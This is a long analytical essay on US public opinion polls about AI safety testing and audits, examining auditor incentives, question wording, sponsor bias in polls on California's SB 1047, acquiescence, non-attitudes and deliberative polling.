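A hired auditor may also be tempted to write a softer report. Ignoring conscience, a soft report pays if

q × V > p × L,

where q is how much the soft report raises the auditor's chance of keeping the client, V is the value of the client's future business, p is the chance that someone exposes the report, and L is what exposure would cost the auditor. Suppose the future business is worth $10 million and a soft report raises the chance of keeping it by 40 percentage points. The expected gain is $4 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, honesty pays only if exposure would cost the auditor more than $80 million.

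Several safeguards would change this calculation. If a public body chose the auditor, q would fall close to zero even if the developer still paid for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits, which would raise p. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would raise L.

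An audit can be useful even if the developer pays for it. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors still rely on the results, partly because regulators oversee those firms. Who pays matters less than whether the developer can replace an auditor it dislikes and whether anyone else sees the findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers currently have a large influence on the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential information.

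The closest polling on such an arrangement is about Fathom's own proposal. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards, licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, 67% of respondents had a positive impression of the idea and 17% had a negative one.

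The 67% does not show that people would accept an auditor that the developer chose and paid. Fathom defines the verifiers as independent and expert-led, so anyone who accepts that definition has no reason to worry about their independence. A competitive market in verification could also let developers shop around for a verifier. The result also does not show that people prefer a voluntary scheme, because Fathom tested reactions to its own idea and did not compare it with compulsory testing.

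Few people trust the companies, so most would probably prefer an auditor the developer did not choose to one it hired. They would probably still prefer a hired auditor to no outside check. In Gallup's survey, 37% were willing to have each company test its own systems, and some of the others might accept a hired auditor as an improvement.

### Experiments on who does the testing

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied who does the testing, which would show how much support depends on the choice of tester. The closest is a seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, which varied whether government authorities or technology firms would develop a proposed regulation. Across all seven countries, people were about three percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if governments developed it. That is a quarter of the effect of making safety the regulation's aim.

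A three-point gap means that government proposals won about 51.5% of the time. The researchers never showed two identical proposals, so any one feature was the same in both proposals in about 43% of pairs. If x is the share who chose the government's proposal when the two differed in who would develop them, then

0.515 = 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × x,

which gives x ≈ 0.53. (With 43% in place of a half, the earlier estimate for safety over innovation falls from 62% to just over 60%.) A 53–47 split is much closer than the government's lead over the companies in Verasight's question, perhaps because people had other features of the proposals to consider. Americans did favour the government, as did people in three of the other countries. Respondents had no clear preference on AI in the workplace, but they favoured the government for policing and warfare, which are closer to the dangers that testers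 of frontier models look for. The experiment offered no independent body, however, and writing a rule is a different task from testing a model.

Verasight's June survey tested the effect of naming a politician, though on a different policy. A random half of the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Naming Sanders lowered support from 69% to 64% overall and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. The overall drop could be due to chance, but the Republican one is probably real. Naming a tester that one party dislikes might have a similar effect.

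To study independence itself, a pollster could describe a compulsory audit and randomly vary four features: whether the company or a public fund pays, whether the company or the government chooses the auditor, whether the public sees the results, and whether a bad result blocks the release. With 2,000 respondents, about 1,000 would see each version of each feature. Under the same assumptions as in the experiment on delays, the estimated effect of each feature would have a margin of error of about four points. If the pollster instead split the respondents among four separate experiments, only 250 would see each version and the margin would be twice as wide.

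Such a survey would show whether respondents to the existing questions take "independent" to mean anything specific. If support hardly changed when the company chose and paid the auditor, the September accord would already provide much of the outside scrutiny people want. If support fell by 20 or 30 points, many of the 89% who support independent review must have in mind an auditor the company does not control.

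## How question wording and sponsorship change the results

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support was 59% on one question and 78% on another. The same people answered both in one sitting, so wording can change a result a good deal. Sponsors of AI polls often want a particular answer. In 2024, rival sponsors in California published results almost 50 points apart on the same bill.

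### Eight questions in one survey

On three of the institute's questions, people read an argument from each side and then said whether they supported or opposed a single proposal. On the other five, they chose between two approaches. They could answer "not sure" on all eight. Results are percentages.

| What the question proposed | The alternative | Case against oversight in the question | For | Against | Not sure |
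|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting "government experts test" models before release | Opposing it | Government influence over companies, slower development | 59 | 23 | 18 |
| Government sets "clear safety standards" and checks compliance | Companies set and check their own | Companies "understand the technology best" | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| "A more formal safety review process" | Opposing it | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65 | 19 | 15 |
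| Companies "required to submit" models for government review | Voluntary review | None | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| Review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed" | "Light-touch oversight" | Red tape, slower innovation | 68 | 20 | 12 |
| Government would "more actively review" models | Helping companies "develop AI quickly" | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69 | 19 | 12 |
| A bill making companies "conduct safety tests" before release | Opposing it | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71 | 13 | 16 |
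| "Regulatory guardrails" for advanced models | "No regulation" | None | 78 | 8 | 14 |

The guardrails question did not mention testing, so the 78% result is weak evidence about testing. Support ranged from 59% to 71% on the seven questions that involved testing, review or compliance checks.

The question with the lowest support mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and the question with 69% support had nearly the same list. The list of harms may have raised support on both questions, but it cannot explain the ten-point difference between them.

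The alternative offered seems to matter more. Only 8% chose no regulation over guardrails, while 24% chose to let companies set their own standards. The clearest evidence comes from another pair of questions in the survey, in which the institute described a policy in almost the same way but changed the alternative. A temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost by 21% to 66% against guardrails. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. Quoting only the 63% would give a poor idea of what those voters wanted.

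Support may also depend on who proposes a policy, especially if it is Trump. The question on formal review attributed the idea to "some White House officials", and 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported it. (The question described an executive order as under consideration, although Trump had signed a voluntary version eight days before the survey began.) When the AI Policy Institute later asked about the accord between Trump and six AI companies, 88% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats supported it. The accord is a voluntary pledge, so some Democrats may have objected to its weakness rather than to Trump's involvement.

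The effect of including arguments against oversight is less clear. Two questions included no such arguments. One produced the 78%, but the other, which asked whether review should be required or voluntary, produced 65%. That is lower than support for the testing bill, even though the question about the bill included warnings about slower innovation and government control.

Any two of the eight questions differ in several ways, which makes it hard to tell why their results differ. Support was 12 points higher for the bill than for the government's existing tests, but the questions differed in who would do the testing, whether companies had a choice, whether Congress was involved and which dangers people read about. If people saw the questions in their published order, they had also read far more about AI by the time they reached the bill. Any of these differences could account for the 12 points,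 and some may have raised support for the bill while others lowered it.

Chance, at least, is an unlikely explanation. When the same n people answer two questions, and a share x support only the first policy while a share y support only the second, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √((x + y − (y − x)²)/n).

The institute has not published how many people belong to both groups of supporters. The share in only the smaller group could be anything from 0 to 29%, and the share in only the larger group is 12 points higher. With an effective sample of 545, the margin of error on that 12-point gap is therefore between 2.7 and 7 points. The three-point gap between support for the bill and support for a review like that for drugs could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error might be as wide as 6.6 points.

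### Checking the institute's report

The AI Policy Institute writes in its June report that it used split-sample experiments on several topics, showing different wordings to random groups of respondents. It gives the result as a range from 59% to 78%.

The survey's crosstabs (AI Policy Institute, 2026), which break down the answers by group, do not support this. Splitting the sample in half would have left about 500 people answering each version, but at least seven of the eight questions each had 1,006 or 1,007 respondents. The topline has a note beside each question that went to only part of the sample, and the eighth has no such note. The institute may have randomised something else, such as the order of the questions, but practically everyone answered every wording.

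Asking the same people every version could have made the results more alike. Someone who has just supported government testing may feel bound to support a formal review when asked about it on the next page. The 19-point range may therefore understate how much wording matters.

In other places, too, the report makes the survey look more consistent than it was. The institute writes that its central questions came "with the counterargument attached", but the guardrails question had none. The report gives the widest gap between the parties as 11 points, on export controls, but the topline shows gaps of 12 points on two of the eight oversight questions and 17 points on the choice between a ban and no regulation, where 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred the ban. The heading of one chart puts Republican support for every oversight measure above 65%, but the chart leaves out five of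 the eight questions, on which Republican support was between 61% and 65%.

These errors do not change the main finding, since a majority favoured oversight on all eight questions. The AI Policy Institute also concedes in its web summary that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

### One figure in the news

In one of the survey's most quoted results, 68% preferred a review like the one for new drugs over an approach in which companies would mostly test their own models and the government would step in mainly after problems occurred.

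A USA TODAY story, published in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram as *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, reported that 68% would support a "formal review process" for the most advanced models. It left out the alternative respondents were offered and the comparison with drugs, so it presented a preference between two options as simple support for one.

On the same day, Twin Cities News Talk's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) attributed the view to 68% of Americans, although the institute had surveyed only likely voters. It also presented the poll as a sign that Republicans had become less sceptical of government intervention, which a single survey cannot show. The headline of Cawley's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) also attributes voters' views to Americans in general.

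That change probably exaggerates support, because likely voters are older than adults in general. Among respondents aged 65 and over, 79% preferred the review, compared with 53% of those under 35. Among the 245 respondents who had not voted for either Trump or Harris in 2024, 52% preferred the review and 24% were unsure.

Some outlets kept more of the question. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) gave all three options from the Morning Consult poll of Republicans and the share who chose each. But changing even one word can describe a different policy. The Bloomberg article in Claims Journal called the "independent safety standards" in Quinnipiac's question benchmarks. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tests for a model, whereas a safety standard could also cover how a company trains its staff or guards its systems.

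### Acquiescence

Some people agree with whatever a question proposes, out of politeness, haste or lack of an opinion. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Suppose a share a of respondents would say yes to anything, and a share s of the others really support the policy. Measured support is then

M = a + (1 − a)s.

Verasight found 89% support for independent review in June 2026. If a fifth of its respondents had said yes automatically, support among the rest would be (0.89 − 0.20)/0.80, or 86%. Support among the rest would be as low as 50% only if 78% of the whole sample had said yes automatically. Automatic agreement, or acquiescence, can add several points to a result like this, but it is very unlikely to have created the majority.

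A pollster can estimate a by showing half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If A is the share who agree with the statement and B the share who agree with its opposite, then

A + B = [a + (1 − a)s] + [a + (1 − a)(1 − s)] = 1 + a.

Suppose 84% of people agreed that companies should have to test their AI models, and 30% agreed that they should not. Then 14% would be agreeing with whichever statement they were given, and 81% of the rest would actually support the requirement. No pollster seems to have published such a pair of questions about AI testing.

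The three agree-or-disagree statements in the AI Policy Institute's survey received its highest support. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Acquiescence may have raised these figures, but respondents also saw no arguments against the statements. The statement about Congress combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should address it, so respondents could not accept one and reject the other.

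The statement on smarter-than-human AI resembles the proposed ban, which would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. Yet 82% of voters agreed with the statement and only 21% chose the ban over guardrails, so at least 61% agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban. The ban would cover more systems, since an AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people, but the gap still suggests that agreement with such a statement is a poor guide to which law people would prefer.

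Careless answers can instead lower measured support. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling warns that some surveys have serious problems with respondents who do not answer in good faith. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks but did not remove them. If 10% of the weighted sample had picked at random among "support", "oppose" and "not sure", the 71% support for the testing bill would mean about 75% support among everyone else.

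### Leaving out the neutral answer

Leaving out a neutral or "not sure" option raises both support and opposition. Verasight found 89% support and 11% opposition for independent review, while the Institute for Family Studies found 82% support and 4% opposition for White House vetting, with 14% neutral. The missing option could explain the whole gap. If the neutral 14% had been made to choose and had split evenly, the institute's result would also have been 89% to 11%, though the match is partly luck because the policies differed. The effect is proportionally larger for opposition, since 11% is almost three times 4%.

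"Neutral" and "not sure" are also different answers, though pollsters often report them in the same column. A neutral person may have thought about a policy and found its advantages and drawbacks about equal, while someone who is unsure may never have considered it.

The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), a July 2024 poll of Californians, included a "not sure" option in one question about the bill but not in a later one. In the first, 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for SB 1047, the California bill on testing advanced models, 15% wanted them to vote against it and 38% were not sure. The institute later asked the same people whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and 60% called it just right and 25% not aggressive enough. At least 38% of the sample therefore appeared to approve of the bill's strength, or to want a stronger bill,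 without having asked for a vote in favour.

None of this would overturn the majorities in the institute's 2026 survey. Even if everyone who was unsure about government testing had opposed it, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents 59% to 41%.

### The rival polls on SB 1047

Before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, its supporters and opponents both had polls suggesting that Californians were on their side.

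David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 77% of likely voters supported the bill in May, including 55% who strongly supported it. According to The American Prospect, the poll was commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill. Pollsters told voters that companies would have to test their most powerful systems "for safety risks before releasing them". If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or face the state's attorney general. The description included no objections to the bill. After voters heard more about its main provisions, support rose to 82%.

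In August the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a Bold Decision poll in which 28% of respondents supported SB 1047, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". Just before answering, they read that such rules might drive companies and jobs out of the state. The question contained nothing about safety tests or catastrophic harm, and no argument for the bill.

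The Chamber's poll therefore measured opposition to fines on startups and provides almost no evidence about views on testing. Its description of the bill was also misleading, since the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the question a push poll question. A push poll is, strictly, a campaign that spreads damaging claims to many voters under the guise of a survey, but Bold Decision conducted a real survey with a loaded question.

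The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill's own language on penalties. The Chamber also had some basis for mentioning an agency, since the AI Policy Institute had listed a new "Frontier Model Division" among the bill's elements in July. When the institute described the division's job as overseeing compliance with safety requirements, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it.

The institute's July poll presented arguments from both sides and found 59% support for the bill. Most respondents supported it despite hearing that it could create red tape and drive companies out of California, though they also heard about tests and weapons. Support was higher for individual elements presented without arguments, at 67% for testing large models and 74% for requiring safety measures. The American Prospect reported that two more polls by the institute in August found 65% and 70% support for the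 bill.

The most useful poll is one that an opponent of SB 1047 helped to write. Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, agreed the wording of *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. In September, 62% of likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

In a later question, the pollsters named some of the bill's supporters, including Elon Musk and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and some of its critics, including Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. Forty-eight percent sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill but only 50% sided with its supporters. Among Republicans, the figures were 53% and 47%. The prominent Democratic critics may have put off some Democratic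 voters, although siding with a bill's supporters is not quite the same as supporting the bill.

*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), published by another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, reports that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill, though most of those voters lived outside California.

| Fieldwork in 2024 | Poll | Respondents | Arguments given | For | Against | Neither |
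|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research | 800 likely voters | None against | 77 | Not published | Not published |
| July 9 | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59 | 20 | 22 |
| August 9–12 | Bold Decision, in Rosenblatt | 1,005 likely voters | Only against | 28 | 46 | 26 |
| September 11–13 | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 voters nationwide | Not published | 80 | Not published | Not published |
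| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute, with Ball | 1,018 likely voters | Both sides | 62 | 25 | 13 |

Support among likely voters in California was 49 points higher with the most favorable description of the bill than with the most hostile one. Some of that gap may come from the three months between the polls or from their methods, since David Binder Research drew names from the voter file and Bold Decision interviewed people online, but most of it must come from the wording. When respondents were given arguments from both sides, about six in ten supported the bill and a fifth to a quarter opposed it. That level of support is closer to the supporters' figure than to the Chamber's.

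The jointly worded poll is still a limited test of how the bill would have fared in a campaign. Its arguments against the bill concerned open-source AI and the concentration of power in the industry, issues that few voters think about. Opponents would probably have campaigned on jobs.

### Who pays for polls on testing

Much of the polling on AI testing comes from organisations with a position on AI policy, including the AI Policy Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute, Demand Progress, Fathom and Anthropic. Opponents of strict rules have also commissioned polls, but few besides the Chamber's have covered testing. The Chamber had a clear interest in the outcome, and CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for vetoing a bill that it believed "would have stifled AI innovation".

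Critics call this advocacy polling, meaning surveys a sponsor designs to produce figures for a campaign. In its 2024 release on the joint poll, the AI Policy Institute described the need for an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" on AI, and said it planned to use polls to build relationships with lawmakers. In the institute's *New Polling* (2026), a lobbyist from the AI Policy Network cited the results as a reason to pass legislation. In its June 2026 report, however, the institute describes its work as independent research.

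In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF accuses Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices in a survey on AI and jobs to find messages that would help Democrats. ITIF accepts, however, that the public's worries about AI are real.

A sponsor can improve a result without falsifying anything by writing a favourable question, publishing only the questions that went well, or describing the answers generously. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, reported that 56% of respondents in Representative Jay Obernolte's California district opposed his "efforts to weaken" the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. If the question also used the word "weaken", it invited opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, the press release for the July 2024 poll on SB 1047, described 59% support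 as an "overwhelming majority".

Publishing the topline partly answers the charge. It lets readers find a loaded question or an exaggerated headline, which is how the errors in the AI Policy Institute's June report were found. The Chamber did not publish its full results at first, and its wording drew criticism after The American Prospect obtained them. Even with a topline, readers cannot see questions that a sponsor asked and left out, or whole surveys that it never released.

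The AI Policy Institute also cites a 2023 check in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and target population. It reports that the results "tracked closely" but gives no figures. Such a check can show that the institute's cheaper web panels produce much the same answers as a better-known pollster's panel, but not that the questions were fair, because a loaded question would have the same effect on both panels. YouGov's respondents are also volunteers, so both panels could share a bias.

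YouGov also conducted surveys for the AI Policy Institute that year, and in August 2023 the institute reported that 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. Its home page gives 82% and 8%. Those figures may come from a later poll, but the 82% looks like a misprint, because the 8% is the same in both places and so is the 83% who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

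A better defence of the AI Policy Institute's results comes from pollsters with no evident stake in AI policy. Verasight found 89% for independent review, Quinnipiac found 86% for safety standards, and the Fox News poll that Balara reported found 80% for the public interest. All three figures are higher than any the institute found on its eight oversight questions, probably in part because the institute always offered "not sure" and usually included an argument against oversight.

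Verasight had no stake in the issue, but its question was still one-sided because it gave no argument against review. The University of Maryland's surveys are stronger evidence because they presented arguments from both sides. In 2024 and 2025, about 80% of respondents still wanted tests after weighing those arguments, though the tests were mostly for programs much narrower than frontier models.

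## Whether people have a settled opinion on AI testing

Support for federal oversight in the AI Policy Institute's survey ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, so some respondents may have made up their minds on the spot. Political scientists use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who had no opinion before the interviewer asked, and they have argued since the 1960s about how common such answers are.

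### People who change their answers

The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, reports that the national totals hardly moved. If people had really been changing their minds, the numbers switching in each direction must have been almost exactly equal.

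Converse also noticed that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. Opinions that drift gradually should be harder to predict over a longer gap. He concluded that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. If a share s have fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a coin between two sides, the share who take the same side twice is

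s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so only 30% of people would have had a real opinion.

A steady national figure does not prove that individuals' opinions are steady. Support for testing in the University of Maryland's surveys stayed between 78% and 81% for two years, but it could have stayed in that range even if many people would have answered differently on another day.

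Lopsided results limit how many people could have picked yes or no at random, because half of them would have chosen the less popular answer. Only 11% of Verasight's respondents opposed independent review, so at most 22% could have answered at random, and at least 78% really supported it. This reasoning fails if people without an opinion tend to say yes.

Other researchers, notably Christopher Achen, blamed vague questions for the instability. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) disputes both explanations. In 53 surveys, Jenke and King asked people the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between, and on average 23% changed their answer. Improving the wording of four questions from a national election survey made no significant difference. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in human choice, which affects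 even people with preferences.

Very different publics can therefore produce the same 23% share of people who change their answer. On Converse's model, it means that 46% of people answer at random. But if everyone has a probability p of supporting a policy each time a pollster asks, the share who change their answer between two polls is 2p(1 − p), which is also 23% when p is 0.87. In that case, everyone has an opinion and leans heavily toward support.

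### Answers built from what comes to mind

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman thought most people have too many opinions on an issue. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), interviewers asked 457 Americans three questions about social policy in May 1987 and interviewed 360 of them again in June. Half the respondents said what came to mind and then answered, while the other half answered first and then explained what they had been thinking.

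People who talked about the issues before answering made about four relevant comments per issue, so few had nothing to say. But about 40% of respondents gave reasons on both sides within one interview, and about two-thirds did so when both interviews were counted. Zaller and Feldman argued that people hold partly conflicting ideas and answer according to whichever is most on their minds at the time.

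Suppose someone has seven reasons to favour AI testing and three to oppose it, and answers a poll based on whichever comes to mind first. This person will say yes 70% of the time and will give different answers in two interviews 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the question adds two more objections, such as red tape and slower innovation, the chance of a yes falls to 7 in 12, or 58%. The person's answer depends a good deal on the wording, even though they lean towards testing.

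### Opinions on laws that do not exist

In 1947 a market researcher, Sam Gill, asked Americans about the Metallic Metals Act, which he had invented, and 70% picked one of the four opinions he offered. In 1978 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which was also fictitious. A third of their local sample took a side, according to Smith, and Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* reports that the two sides were about equal.

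Later versions found fewer invented opinions. In a YouGov poll about the same act, 9% of Britons wanted to repeal it and 9% wanted to keep it (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*). In a HuffPost and YouGov poll, nearly a quarter of Americans gave an opinion on a made-up law about Ukraine, while 76% said they did not know enough. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, also found that a significant minority of Britons would give opinions on policy issues that do not exist.

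Many of these answers were guesses based on the name. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure law, many supporters seem to have assumed that it would curb inflation, though it dealt with bank regulation. The phrase "AI safety testing" gives an even stronger hint, since few people oppose safety. People with no prior opinion would probably tend to say yes, and there may be more of them than the 22% calculated above.

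An answer that people guess from general principles can still reflect a real opinion. Smith points out that a person can oppose raising the minimum wage on principle without knowing what it is. Similarly, someone who thinks companies should check dangerous products before selling them can favour AI testing without having heard of the government's testing office.

### What this predicts for polls on AI

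If most people answering questions about AI testing had no real opinion, support should vary widely with the wording, and many people should choose "not sure" when a pollster offers it. Zaller and Feldman's account also predicts wording effects, but it predicts that fewer people will have nothing to say.

The wording of the AI Policy Institute's eight questions did affect the answers. Only 12% to 18% of people were unsure, even though offering a "don't know" option typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 points, according to Smith. That low share looks more like what Zaller and Feldman would expect. Far more people say they don't know when asked about specifics, as when 56% of Verasight's respondents said they did not know enough about the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

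People who avoid taking a side don't always lack an opinion. In a national survey on wind energy that Smith cites, interviewers judged that 45% of people who answered "don't know" were torn between the options. People seem similarly torn about AI. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 70% of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences and 52% expected valuable ones, so at least 21% must have expected both. On statements about AI's effects and whether creating it is right, between 17% and 37% chose "neither agree nor disagree".

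### The same people, four months apart

No published survey seems to have asked the same people twice about AI testing. The closest evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer 2026. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 for how AI would affect the country and 0.55 for whether they wanted data centres nearby. A correlation of 1 would mean that the spring answers predicted the summer ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them at all. Even for a question about behaviour, how often people used AI, the correlation was only 0.66, partly because habits change.

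The center gave no correlation for whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but its margins of error allow an estimate. Following the same people narrowed the margin on the change from about ±4.65 points to ±3.7, because it multiplies the variance by 1 − r, where r is the correlation. After an adjustment for the slightly smaller number of people,

1 − r ≈ (3.7/4.65)² × (1,241/1,325) ≈ 0.59,

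so r is about 0.4. Since 65% said "too little" in spring and 68% in summer, about 53% must have said it both times and 27% only once. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 44% would have said it only once.

This estimate is rough because it assumes weighting affected both margins equally. The news about dangerous models that spring also gave some people good reason to change their minds. But the 27% is close to the share who changed their answers in Jenke and King's experiments, which suggests that opinion on regulating AI is about as stable as opinion on other public issues.

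### Support after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to find out what people think after they have considered a question. In its 2025 survey, respondents read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers and rated ten arguments, alternating between the two sides, before giving their opinion on the proposal to test AI programs that make important decisions about people. The table shows the percentage who found each argument convincing.

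| Argument | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|
| **For testing** | | |
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 39 | 83 |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 40 | 84 |
| AI has made damaging errors, such as false accusations of fraud | 47 | 84 |
| Companies use AI to profit at customers' expense | 45 | 82 |
| Many AI programs are biased against some groups | 33 | 77 |
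| **Against testing** | | |
| Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 20 | 60 |
| Industry can develop tests faster than government | 22 | 64 |
| Companies are already liable for harm | 20 | 62 |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them | 19 | 59 |
| Federal bureaucrats would build their own bias into the tests | 25 | 69 |

After reading the arguments, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. At least 48% (69 + 79 − 100) favoured it despite finding the argument about bureaucrats convincing. Like Zaller and Feldman's respondents, they seem to have had reasons on both sides. The argument about bureaucrats was the most persuasive objection and the last argument they read, so it was fresh in their minds when they answered.

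The gap between the two sides is wider for strong reactions. On average, 41% found an argument for testing very convincing, compared with 21% for an argument against. However, the presentation somewhat favoured testing. The briefing compared AI testing with drug testing before respondents saw any arguments. Several arguments in favour also described identifiable victims, such as people who lost their homes after a false accusation, while the objections were mostly about general principles.

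Some of the support was lukewarm. Besides the 70% who rated the proposal 6 or higher out of 10, 15% gave it a 5 ("just tolerable" on the questionnaire) and 15% rated it lower. At least 9% of respondents therefore favoured a proposal they considered no better than tolerable. If the final question had offered a neutral option and everyone who gave a 5 had chosen it, the result might have been about 70% in favour and 15% against.

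The 78% support for audits of programs already in use is weaker evidence of considered opinion, because respondents read no separate arguments about audits. After reading two arguments on each side, 74% supported requiring companies to tell the government how they had trained their AI. One argument in favour, which 78% found convincing, was that tests and audits cannot examine every possible output.

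These results do not apply directly to frontier models, because people can easily imagine loan or hiring software treating them unfairly. Supporters also did not have to agree on who would do the testing. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey, three-quarters of voters favoured an international agency to monitor and regulate large-scale AI projects that could cause international harm. That proposal is closer to frontier AI but very different from a domestic testing rule.

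The surveys also had no comparison group that answered without the briefing, so they do not show how many people it persuaded. They measure what Americans might think after spending about 20 minutes on the subject. The results are good evidence of how much support might remain after a fair debate, but they reveal little about how many people already had an opinion.

### Deliberation

In a Deliberative Poll, participants answer a questionnaire, read background material, discuss the issues in small groups and then answer again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI that makes decisions about people. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which helps separate the effect of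 deliberation from that of news during the same period.

Deliberative groups tend to be small because they are expensive to assemble. With 202 participants and 273 controls, the margin of error on a difference between the national groups is about seven points when support is near 80%, even before weighting. A forum of this size could detect a large drop in support for testing but not a modest one.

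An earlier forum on AI chatbots, organised with Meta, drew 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found that some opinions changed substantially after deliberation and that differences between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed. People's first reactions to AI policy therefore don't always predict their considered opinions. In November 2025 the Stanford lab held another forum with several technology companies, this time on AI agents. No American forum seems to have discussed mandatory tests for frontier models.

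### Knowledge and use of AI

If support for testing came mainly from ignorance of AI, it should be lower among people who know or use AI more. The evidence is mixed. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, support rose from 75% among people with a high school education or less to 93% among people with postgraduate degrees. Independents had heard the least about AI (21% said they had heard nothing about recent developments), and only 63% of them favoured testing. Education and party affiliation are not the same as knowledge of AI, but these figures give no reason to think that learning more would turn people against testing.

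Heavy users of AI are somewhat less likely to want more regulation. In spring 2026, 60% of people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 70% of light users. By summer the gap was seven points, about as large as chance alone could produce. In both waves, heavy users were more likely than light users to think the amount of regulation was about right. They were not more likely to think there was too much.

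It is hard to tell whether using AI reassures people or whether people who worry less use it more. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that concern about AI was related to experience with chatbots, trust in science, gender and whether people preferred precaution to unrestricted innovation. A person's general attitude to risk could influence both how much they use AI and whether they want it tested.

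### Careless and false answers

Respondents who click through a survey to collect the reward can look like people without an opinion, particularly on opt-in panels. The Program for Public Consultation removed respondents who failed to pick April as the odd one out from a list of weekdays, or who went through the first quarter of the survey at about three times normal reading speed. It also asked what people had done in the past week, with options that included winning an Olympic gold medal and getting a licence to operate a type of submarine.

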